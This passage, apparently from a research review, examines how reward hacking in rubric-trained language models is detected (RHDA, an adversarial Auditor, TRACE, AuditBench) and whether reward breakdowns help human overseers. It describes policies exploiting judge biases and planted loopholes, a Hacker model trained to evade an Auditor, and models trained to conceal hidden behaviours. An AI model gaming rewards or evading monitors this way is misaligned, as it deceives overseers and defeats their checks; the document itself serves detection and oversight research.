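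The damage varied by bias. The medical policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without any bias. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the score to 36.1, while training with the word and tone biases raised it only slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

### Why the policy found some biases sooner

The odds ratio in the table compares how often good responses (those with a rubric score above 0.5) and bad ones contained the favoured feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. For self-praise on VerInstruct, the ratio of 0.53 means that the odds of finding self-praise in a good response were about half the odds in a bad one. Wang, Hao and colleagues argue that training on the rubric therefore discourages self-praise at first, so the policy takes longer to learn that it increases reward. When a feature already accompanies good responses, training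 reinforces both.

Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio always went with a later onset. The pattern was less consistent across datasets. When Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench with either bonus, yet its onset came nearly 200 steps later. They concluded that the relationship held, but these results contradict it. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 brought the onset of the word bias forward from step 133 to step 70.

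A model that finds a bias may still be unable to exploit it fully. After onset, use of the format shortcut grew much more slowly than use of the others. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to write in the favoured format, it did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% when they asked for the behaviours favoured by the other three biases.

A detector's early finds are harder for an overseer to judge. For example, a friendly closing line that has always accompanied good medical answers doesn't look like an exploit when it becomes more common.

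### An agent that searches the log

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA). It is a language model with tools for reading responses, checking for common shortcuts, running its own Python code and keeping track of hypotheses. It receives the step number, prompt, response and total reward for each logged example, along with the rubrics. In one run on the HealthBench word bias, it worked as follows:

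1. It compared responses from early, middle and late in training.
2. It noticed that later responses often closed with a "feel free" phrase, and took this as its hypothesis.
3. It counted the phrase at several steps to find where its use began to rise.
4. It read more responses around that point and reported an onset at step 91, the same as the reference.

An exploratory version running on a different model skipped most of the third step. It looked mainly at the beginning and end of a VerInstruct run and correctly concluded that the policy was hacking, but it dated the onset to the final checkpoint, step 631, when the reference onset was step 116. RHDA made the same kind of mistake in some runs when the researchers limited its tool calls.

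They compared RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with two simpler monitors. The monitors read the policy's reasoning and final answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, with three examples per step, and judged each step separately. Only one of them saw the total reward. The table gives results for the versions that used the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus:

| Setting | Reference | RHDA | Claude Code | Monitor | Monitor with reward |
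|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | 91 | missed | missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | 96 | missed | missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 | 190 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 | 263 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | missed | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 | 290 |
| Total error in steps | | 120 | 198 | 217 (three runs) | 300 (three runs) |

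RHDA found all six cases. Its total error was 120 steps, 82 of which came from the format run, where use of the shortcut grew so gradually that the reference range is 142 steps wide. On the three runs that the monitors detected, RHDA's total error was 102 steps. Part of its advantage comes from using about 17 times as many tokens as a monitor, though at roughly five cents per run the cost would be small for a developer.

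Giving the monitor the reward didn't make it more accurate, but this is weak evidence that the reward is useless to a detector. When the test was repeated, the reported onset typically varied by about 164 steps without the reward and 119 with it, so a difference of 83 steps across three runs could easily be chance. Also, a monitor that judges each step separately can't detect whether the reward is rising.

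RHDA was better at identifying when the hacking began than what it was. It placed the start of the HealthBench tone bias to within seven steps but described the problem as padding with commentary about the answer. It labelled the HealthBench word bias "length inflation", although its evidence included the "feel free" phrase. A developer who acted on the label alone might have penalised long answers and left the real shortcut in place.

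The biggest gap in the evaluation is that it couldn't measure false alarms, because all six test runs contained hacking. Suitable clean runs existed, including the two in which the policy never exploited the bias. Testing RHDA on them would help show how often it mistakes a harmless change for an exploit, since some phrase or habit becomes more common in almost any training run. RHDA also read the complete logs after training, whereas a detector used during training would have no late responses to compare with the early ones.

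### What RHDA was not allowed to see

The experiment doesn't test whether a breakdown of the reward helps a detector, because no detector in the comparison had a record of which criteria a response had met. RHDA could read the rubrics, but Wang, Hao and colleagues had removed $J$ and $b$ from the logs so that no detector could look up the answer.

The reference onsets come from a decomposed reward, and plotting $b$ would show when the hacking begins. But the experimenters had a component for self-praise only because they had added a bias towards it themselves. A developer who knew that the judge favoured self-praise would correct the judge instead of plotting $b$.

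Restoring the marks for each criterion wouldn't make a fair test either, because CHERRL adds its bonus after the judge has applied the rubric. If the rubric score is 0.6 and the raw reward is 1.1, an overseer with the marks can find the extra 0.5 by subtraction. A real judge that is biased toward self-praise instead passes criteria that the response hasn't met, so the marks still add up to the reward. A better experiment would convert the bonus into undeserved passes on individual criteria, then give those marks to some detectors and only the totals to others.

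### Reading the reward model's activations

Some detectors look inside the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a small network called the Auditor, which reads 4,096 activations from just before the reward model's final score. It outputs $A$, the probability that a response earned its score honestly. (The lead researchers also built IR3, which looks for hacking in a reconstructed reward.)

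The Auditor learns by competing with a second model, the Hacker, which tries to get high rewards without being caught. Apart from a penalty for straying too far from its starting point, the Hacker earns

$$R + 0.5\ln A.$$

A response loses 0.05 points if the Auditor assigns it a 90% probability of being genuine, and 1.15 points if the probability is 10%. As the Hacker finds ways around the Auditor, the Auditor trains on the responses it failed to detect.

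Beigi, Jin and colleagues then collected 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with rewards above 0.85, and compared three average scores:

| | Genuine | Exploitative |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.82 | 0.19 |

The total reward was bound to do badly here because the researchers chose responses with similar rewards. The comparison with GPT-4 is more interesting because it suggests that the activations contain information that a capable reader of the text can miss. But the Auditor could have learned partly to recognise the Hacker's writing, since its training examples of exploitation came from the Hacker and the genuine responses came from a dataset of human preferences. Testing it on honest answers by the same model would help rule this out.

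The Auditor works best on the kinds of hacking it trained on, where it scored between 0.79 and 0.84 (0.5 is chance). An Auditor trained on sycophancy scored 0.77 on excessive length but only 0.58 on cheating in programming tasks.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues then used the Auditor during training, multiplying the reward by $A^2$ for sycophancy and length. At the average scores in the table, a genuine response would keep 67% of its reward and an exploitative one less than 4%. With the Auditor, 38.4% of answers were sycophantic, compared with 72.4% under ordinary training, and helpfulness was slightly higher. These results make it less likely that the Auditor was only recognising who wrote the text. But training with the Auditor also pressures the policy to evade it, as with Kimi K2's hack-check layer.

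None of this gives an overseer a readable breakdown. The 4,096 activations are unlabeled, and the Auditor returns a single probability without an explanation.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) also focuses on weaknesses in the evaluator. Its Evaluator Stress Test aims to detect systems that exploit those weaknesses instead of getting better at the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues place the test outside rubric-based training, saying its settings either don't involve language models or use direct preference optimization, which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

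### Measuring how early a policy can earn the reward

A policy that has found a loophole often doesn't need to do the work it shows. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned this into a detector called TRACE. It cuts off the policy's written reasoning at different points, makes the policy answer immediately, and checks how much reward the answer gets. If $\bar R(f)$ is the average reward after a fraction $f$ of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

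$$\text{TRACE}=\int_0^1 \bar R(f)\,df.$$

A policy that can earn full reward after 10% of its reasoning, but none before that, scores 0.9, while one that needs 90% of its reasoning scores 0.1. TRACE flags responses that score above the policy's average before training. This assumes that the policy wasn't already hacking at that point.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. One loophole put the correct answer to a maths problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. Another was a checker that accepted any negative number, so the policy worked through the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of its answer. The reasoning looked normal in both cases, so the exploits were hard to detect for a monitor that read only the reasoning.

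F1 combines the share of hacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. On tasks with leaked answers, TRACE had an F1 of nearly 1.0 in maths and 0.6 in programming. A much larger model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7 in maths and below 0.1 in programming.

TRACE can also help identify an unknown loophole. In one experiment, about a quarter of the maths problems contained the leaked answer. The researchers sorted the responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly pointed to the problem number, but it didn't find the loophole when the researchers grouped responses by the reasoning monitor's verdicts instead.

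All of this requires only the total reward. TRACE gets extra information by measuring the reward again under different conditions, much as the response-editing methods do with reward models. But it works only if honest answers depend on the reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that policies relied less on their reasoning for multiple-choice questions. A policy can also write a reasonable medical answer with little reasoning, so TRACE might not reliably separate honest from hacked answers on many of the tasks that developers grade with rubrics.

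Complicated loopholes need a different detector. Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. The policy then had to work out the answer in writing, so a large model reading its reasoning could catch the hack.

### Informative tools that don't help an investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps a detector find hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as deferring to users or inventing citations, and trained the models not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

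The agent could always chat with the model. The researchers gave it different additional tools and ran it 16 times per model with each:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Special prompting methods | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same methods, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

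Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone often failed to improve the agent's investigations. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it to the agent, which may not use the tool enough, may fail to separate useful output from noise, or may fail to draw the right conclusion from the right evidence. Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any type of model.

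The Petri summaries helped the agent identify one behaviour but made it worse at identifying another. With the summaries, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 without them, but the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and cover a fairly narrow range of behaviour.

These weren't reward-hacking investigations, and the agent had no training logs. As in CHERRL's test runs, every model had something to find, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated, and ten guesses is a generous allowance. Still, the results suggest that a reward breakdown shouldn't be judged only by the information it contains. A careful analyst could find an exploit using a separate curve for each criterion, while the same curves might not help a detection agent or might lead it to suspect the wrong criterion.

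### A planned test of reward decomposition

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes EvalXRL, a benchmark in which a language-model coding agent would try to repair a faulty reinforcement-learning system. The benchmark would compare an agent that has a tool showing how much each component contributes to the reward with an agent that has no explanation tool. In a third condition, the agent would be told what the fault is, to show how much of the difficulty lies in diagnosis.

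Several of the planned faults are cases of reward hacking. In one, the cooling system in a simulated data centre learns to keep switching its temperature settings, which lowers the energy cost at each moment but breaks longer-term safety limits. In another, a traffic controller switches its lights back and forth to get more cars through per second, but the queues get longer.

The benchmark scores the repaired system's performance $P_{\text{post}}$ against that of the broken system and a healthy one:

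$$\text{repair score}=\frac{P_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}},$$

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off in the main score. If the broken system scores 20, the healthy one 100 and the repaired one 60, the repair score is 0.5. If an agent without the breakdown would have reached 0.4, the breakdown gets credit for the remaining 0.1. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six attempts for each combination of fault and tool.

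They predict that at least one tool will make repairs worse for at least one fault by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They will test this using scores without the cut-off, because with it a harmful repair would look the same as one that did nothing.

The design comes closer to a fair test of decomposition than any of the detector studies, but it would measure repair rather than detection, because the coding agent knows from the start that something is wrong. Even without an explanation tool, the agent can read the source code, including the reward function, and could write code to log each component. The comparison would therefore show how much a ready-made breakdown helps an agent that could build one, and would probably understate how much it helps an overseer who sees only the total reward. Rachum and colleagues had not run the pilot when they published the proposal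 in August 2026, and left the results to a follow-up paper.

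## Experiments with people who inspect reward components

EvalXRL would test coding agents, but researchers have already tested reward breakdowns with people. In most of these experiments, participants watched an agent play a simple game and tried to work out how it chose its actions.

### How reward bars work

The breakdown is a bar chart, known as *reward-decomposition bars*. A common type of game-playing agent learns a forecast, $Q(s,a)$, of the future reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later rewards counting for less. It then takes the action with the highest forecast. To produce the bars, programmers split the reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. The agent learns a separate forecast for each type $c$, and the overall forecast is the sum:

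$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

After each move, the agent adjusts every forecast using the reward it has just received:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[R_c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

Here $R_c$ is the new reward of type $c$, and $Q_c(s',a')$ is the forecast for the agent's next move. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly forecasts change, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose the forecast for destroying enemy forts is 50, the agent earns 100 points for destroying one, and the forecast for its next move is 40. The bracket equals $100+0.9\times40=136$, so the forecast rises from 50 to 58.6.

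In their game, the agent controls a tank and must attack one of up to four objects at each turn. It gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when it or its allies do. Imagine that an enemy tank is attacking a friendly city, and the agent ignores it and attacks an enemy fort. With invented forecasts, and leaving out friendly forts, the bars might show:

| Type of reward | Attack the fort | Attack the tank |
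|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | +60 | +35 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | +90 | +55 |
| City damaged | −25 | −10 |
| City destroyed | −45 | −15 |
| Total | 80 | 65 |

The totals show only that attacking the fort has the higher forecast, but the bars show that this is because 60 extra points from enemy forts outweigh 45 extra points of harm to the city. Someone who wanted the agent to protect the city would immediately see that the reward gives the city too little weight.

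Logged reward components, by contrast, show only the rewards a policy has already received. The bars also cover actions the agent didn't take, but they depend on the agent's forecasts, which may be wrong.

### Understanding the tank agent

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course. They randomly assigned each session to one of four conditions: no explanation, the bars, saliency maps (pictures of which parts of the game most affect the agent's forecasts), or both the bars and the maps. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw what it did along with any explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions on four basic ideas worth 25 points each, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

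Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw none ($p=0.005$). The gap was about 23 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, judging by the variance figures in the longer account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020).

The experiment was too small to settle whether bars help on their own. People who saw bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than people who didn't ($p=0.012$), by about 0.46 standard deviations. But with roughly 31 people per group, a direct comparison of bars alone against no explanation would miss an effect of that size more than half the time.

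The result most relevant to oversight is that eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, pointed out a flaw in the agent's forecasts. During training, the agent sometimes explored by making random moves, including attacks on its own side, and it learned to include the resulting losses in its forecasts. The random moves stopped after training but the forecasts stayed the same, so the bars predicted heavy losses from friendly damage even when the agent was attacking an enemy. It is unlikely to be chance that only people who had seen the bars pointed this out, although the researchers singled out this pattern from among 18 categories of remark. Of the 62 participants who saw the bars, 54 didn't mention the flaw.

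Bars also seemed to help participants predict the agent's oddest habit, ignoring enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack. The agent may have done this because none of the six reward types covers enemy tanks. In one case like the example above, 77% of participants wrongly predicted the agent's move, and many of them expected it to attack the tank. At all three decisions that involved enemy tanks, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them. These decisions were the closest the experiment came to testing whether people notice something missing from a reward.

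The extra information had drawbacks. Among people who saw an explanation, those who saw bars reported more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps, by 0.54 standard deviations. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. On three decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with no explanation made the best.

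People who saw only bars were also significantly less likely than the other groups to cite the current state of the game when explaining their predictions. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants may have spent too much time looking at the chart. Component curves could similarly draw a language model overseer's attention away from the responses, where people have found exploits such as self-praise.

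### Identifying what an agent prefers

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues asked people to work out agents' priorities. They trained four agents to drive on a motorway and three to play Pacman, each with different reward weights. One driving agent earned up to 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants compared two kinds of reward at a time and said which one the agent prioritised, or that it had no preference.

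After exclusions, the driving task had 127 participants and the Pacman task had 159. Half of the conditions included bars. The researchers also varied which situations they showed, using either common ones or ones where the agent's choice mattered most.

People who saw bars did better in both tasks, whichever situations they saw. Septon and colleagues give no effect sizes, but their test statistics are counts of how often a person from one group outscored a person from another, and adding these up gives a minimum for the advantage of bars. A random participant who saw bars would outscore a random participant who didn't at least 65% of the time in the driving task and at least 79% of the time in Pacman, counting ties as half a win.

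Even so, many answers were wrong. When people had to decide whether the fast-driving agent put speed ahead of changing lanes, 44% to 55% of those with bars were right, compared with 18% to 26% of those without. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time.

In the Pacman task, an overseer can learn more from a forecast than from the reward code. The agent earns 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost. The agent trained on the unweighted reward concentrated on ordinary pills, which are far more numerous, although someone who saw only the point values might expect it to chase ghosts. The bars reflect this because the forecasts depend on what the agent can collect. In CoastRunners, similar bars might have shown that the boat's expected reward came from hitting the same few targets, if the programmers had separated the targets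 by location.

Two features of the design make the size of the benefit uncertain. People with bars saw still images, while people without them saw short videos, so the groups differed in more than the bars. In Pacman, the researchers also based the correct answers partly on the agents' forecasts. The bars display those forecasts, so people with bars had an advantage in matching the answer key.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used the driving task to compare bars with another kind of explanation. Their videos show what the agent did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-choice action. They recruited 147 people for a first study, in which each person saw one type of explanation, and 50 for a second, in which each person saw three. After exclusions, 115 and 49 remained. The table shows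 the average share of correct answers:

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos of the agent | 31% | not included |
| Videos of the alternative action | 42% | 40% |
| Bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and videos of the alternative action | 64% | 63% |

The combination clearly beat bars alone. In the first study, a randomly chosen person who saw both would outscore one who saw only bars about 76% of the time. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice could have improved their scores, but the first study doesn't have this problem. Amitai and colleagues report no test of bars alone against ordinary videos, so the 14-point gap between those two could be partly chance.

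It's also unclear how good a score of 45% is. Amitai and colleagues describe bars as better than guessing, which would be true if participants could also answer that the agent had no preference, as they could in the earlier study. But their sample question mentions only two options, and with two, 45% would be slightly worse than guessing.

Participants were poor judges of which explanation helped them. In the second study, 53% ranked the combination last, even though it produced the best scores. In the first study, participants rated their confidence at 3.80 out of 5 with bars and 4.03 with the combination, a difference that wasn't significant. A developer who chose a monitoring display based on overseers' preferences could easily choose the wrong one.

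A forecast may need to separate kinds of reward to be useful for this sort of task. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested a forecast divided by time instead. They showed 100 people the expected reward at each of the next 40 steps of a Pacman game and asked which of four goals the agent was pursuing. Participants were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They were right 50.5% of the time for an agent trained to lose a life quickly, the only one with negative rewards, but averaged about 30% for the other three goals. Accuracy was higher, at 53%, with short videos of similar situations from training. Across the types of explanation, people were often highly overconfident.

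### Finding faults with a set procedure

In most of the experiments above, people were asked to understand an agent. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), from the same group at Oregon State, asked them to find mistakes, which is closer to an overseer's job. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) explain in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that no combination of bars and saliency maps had worked best everywhere. They also came to think that participants were spending much of their effort working out how to use the explanations. The group therefore adapted the US Army's after-action review, a debriefing procedure, as AAR/AI.

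Khanna and colleagues recruited 65 people who had played at least ten hours of strategy games but had never taken an AI class. They randomly assigned 33 participants to follow the procedure and 32 to work without it. Everyone watched a replay of an AI system losing a simplified StarCraft 2 game and examined its reasoning at two points.

Both groups saw the same explanation, a diagram of moves the system had considered and the game states it predicted would follow. The diagram also showed each move's predicted chance of winning, split into bars for the different ways the game could end. These bars showed probabilities of outcomes, not amounts of reward, but they broke down a single number much as decomposed rewards do.

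The groups differed in how they worked through this material:

| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions after each decision | What the system did, why, and what should change | What the system did |
| Order of inspection | Finish each row of the diagram before starting another | Move around freely |
| Labels for problems | Optional | Not available |

The diagram contained ten known faults, five at each point. Half were impossible predictions about the next state of the game, such as two new soldiers from a building that can make only one per round. The other half were wrong predictions about who would win. In one case, the system predicted a better than 99% chance of winning if it bought one marine, but a 0.1% chance if it bought two. The faults occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in early trials rarely found the subtle ones.

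The researchers gave credit for locating a fault and for describing it. Recall is the share of available credit a participant earned, and precision compares the faults they found with the number of problems they reported.

| | With the procedure | Without it | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 | |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% | 1.12 |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% | 0.51 |

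The procedure nearly tripled recall, and precision rose too, so people weren't just reporting everything they saw. The gain in precision is less certain ($p=0.046$). People who followed the procedure also spent significantly longer, which may explain some of their advantage. The experiment can't separate the effects of the questions, the fixed order and the labels.

Because both groups saw the same diagram, the experiment can't show whether the diagram itself helped. It does show how little people may get from a readable explanation without a method for checking it. The group without the procedure earned only 8% of the credit, even though every fault was on the screen and the researchers had told them to look for problems. (Session length was a constraint, and low precision doesn't mean that every other report was wrong, because participants could report anything they considered a bad decision.)

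Participants who described more of their problems in terms of arithmetic, game rules or the system's predictions tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.54. Some counted the soldiers before and after a move and noticed that the numbers didn't add up. An overseer of a rubric-trained policy could similarly choose a criterion, find the sentence that supposedly meets it, and record whether the mark is right before moving on. Nobody has tested whether this kind of procedure helps people find reward hacking.

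### How far the results carry over

Reward bars probably help people work out what a game-playing agent prefers, but to spot reward hacking, an overseer also has to compare those preferences with what the developer wanted. In the driving task, the agent that favoured speed was doing exactly what it was rewarded for, and participants didn't have to decide whether that was a fault, so a person could answer every question correctly and still not recognise an exploit.

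The components in these games were also accurate by construction, since the game code directly recorded events such as the fall of a fort. A rubric judge, by contrast, may record that an answer explains a risk when it only mentions one. The agent in the tank game wrongly predicted friendly damage, but that error was in its forecasts, not in the reward terms. No one in these experiments had to deal with a component that rose for the wrong reason, which is the main danger with rubrics and attribute heads.

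The amount of information also differs. The tank agent had at most four actions and six kinds of reward, so its chart had up to 24 bars, and some people still found it overwhelming. A single medical prompt with 16 sampled responses and 20 criteria produces 320 marks. People can compare these marks to see how different answers to the same question earned their scores, much as they can compare actions in a bar chart. But the marks describe finished answers, while the bars show what each action is predicted to lead to.

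Most participants were students or online workers with little knowledge of AI, and experts might use a breakdown better. The closest evidence on experts comes from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, which tested 11 reinforcement learning practitioners on the Hungry Thirsty task, for which many experts had written faulty rewards. The practitioners chose between reward functions, sometimes by reading the functions alone and sometimes with a score for how well each function matched a person's preferences between behaviours. Adding the score raised their success rate by 41%. They could read the functions in both conditions, so the improvement came from the information about what the person wanted. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that even experts may need a check against the intended goal more than further detail about the reward.

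### No direct test with language models

A search of arXiv found no experiment that randomly assigned people to see either a reward breakdown or only the total while they looked for reward hacking in language models. Quan and colleagues compared language models, rather than people, as detectors. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), two experts checked automated labels by judging whether responses showed hacking. They agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of the dialogue cases and with a different detector on 95% of the summaries. This suggests that people can recognise familiar kinds of hacking, such as redundancy and excessive caution, when given a description, but it doesn't show whether seeing the reward components would help.

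*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for AI agents, examined where the evidence of hacking appears. Two language-model judges agreed that 681 runs contained reward hacking. In 409 of those, at least one judge considered the exploit directly visible in the agent's submission. In one type of task, all 41 cases that both judges identified required evidence from the record of the agent's work. The researchers caution that these figures describe the evidence the judges cited, not the chance that a human monitor would notice the exploit.

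Recruiting enough people for a direct test is feasible. If a breakdown helped as much as bars did in the tank game, about 75 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, and Septon and colleagues recruited 164 for each of their tasks. Suitable training runs are harder to find. Even if experimenters converted CHERRL's bonus into undeserved passes on individual criteria, CHERRL would provide only eight runs. That is too few to show that the result holds for other kinds of hacking, however many people review them.

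## How a readable breakdown can make people miss errors

A breakdown of the reward could make overseers miss errors they would otherwise catch, because they may take each component's name as evidence that someone measured the thing named, and so check less. Suppose a component labelled "factual accuracy" holds steady at 95% during training. The overseer assumes that something checked the facts and spends the available time looking for other problems. If the judge was actually rewarding a confident tone, the overseer may miss invented facts that would have been obvious from reading the answers.

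The harm a readable breakdown does depends on how much checking it replaces. Suppose that 5% of responses contain a fault that the overseer would recognise on sight. An overseer who reads 50 responses has a $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%, chance of seeing at least one faulty response, while one who reads 10 has a 40% chance. If the overseer reads 10 instead of 50 because of the breakdown, the breakdown would have to reveal the fault by itself 87% of the time to make up for the lost reading.

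The relevant experiments come from other fields, and none tests whether seeing a label leads people to miss a fault in a reward.

### Accuracy ratings that depend on tone

The names of some reward-model heads seem to be wrong, so trusting a component's name can be a mistake. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports a similar problem in human ratings. Crowdworkers marked language models' answers for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, contradictions and repetition. A different group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5.

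As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but there was no reason to expect more false statements in them, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts in absolute terms. The crowdworkers still marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression of an answer and let it influence every specific mark. GPT-3.5's attribute scores for the Mona Lisa answers showed much the same pattern.

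In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. Hosking and colleagues carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

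The researchers acknowledge that their marks aren't a neutral standard, but the result is still a strong reason to doubt that named attributes measure only what they are named for. A "factuality" head trained on ratings like these would partly measure assertiveness, so a policy could raise its factuality score by sounding more certain.

Separate ratings still had some value, because factual errors had little effect on the overall scores. An overseer with only those scores would have learned even less about accuracy.

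### Trust in numbers

In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) studied whether people trust numbers more than they should. Participants watched three robots cross dangerous terrain to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots took identical actions but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only stated what it was doing, and the third displayed numerical forecasts of how useful each action would be. Reward bars split the same kind of forecast into parts.

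Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI. They found that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers", and that the people with an AI background were more prone to it. This is a concern for reward oversight, because the people who read training logs usually have one.

However, the study measured impressions, such as how intelligent each robot seemed and how much confidence it inspired. Participants didn't have to find an error, so the results can't show whether their faith in numbers would have made them miss one. The numbers were also forecasts for actions, not scores for named qualities such as accuracy.

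### People who saw the formula corrected it less

The best evidence that a readable model can make people worse at correcting errors comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. In its shortest form, for an apartment with $b$ bathrooms and $s$ square feet, the model predicts

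$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000\,b + \$1{,}000\,s - \$260{,}000.$$

Some participants saw this formula, with the contribution of each part, and others saw only the predicted price. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two or eight facts about the apartment. Everyone saw all eight facts and, for nearly every apartment, the same prediction. Comparing participants who saw the formula with those who saw only the price is close to comparing a decomposed reward with its total, because only the presentation of the model differed.

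People who saw the two-part formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict, by about 0.9 standard deviations in each of the first two experiments. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model values it at about \$1.5 million, of which \$700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. This is clearly too much for a one-bedroom home, so participants should have moved their own estimates well below the model's. The table shows how much less they moved their estimates away from the model's when they could see the formula, in standard deviations calculated from the published test statistics. Experiment 4 has two figures because it also included a smaller version of the apartment.

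| Experiment | What was different | Reduction in correction when the formula was visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | Prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | 0.01, not significant |
| 4, no warning | People didn't have to guess the model's prediction | 0.37 and 0.35 |
| 4, with warning | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | 0.00 and 0.16, neither significant |

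The effect appeared in three experiments, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but it was modest. In the first experiment, it was roughly \$37,000 on the \$1.5 million apartment. On a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price.

Having a model caused a larger problem. The apartment with two bathrooms sold for \$649,000, but the two-part formula predicts \$1.19 million. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, by over half a standard deviation in the first experiment. An opaque total can therefore also pull people's judgments towards it, and showing the formula made this somewhat worse.

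Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice the strange combination of rooms. They tested this idea with a warning, which improved people's estimates and largely removed the difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't. But the warning would also have helped if people had noticed the extra bathrooms and accepted the price because the formula gave a reason for it. If overload were the whole explanation, people should have been clearly worse at correcting errors when shown eight parts instead of two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of that kind. People shown the eight-part formula did give the least accurate estimates on ordinary apartments.

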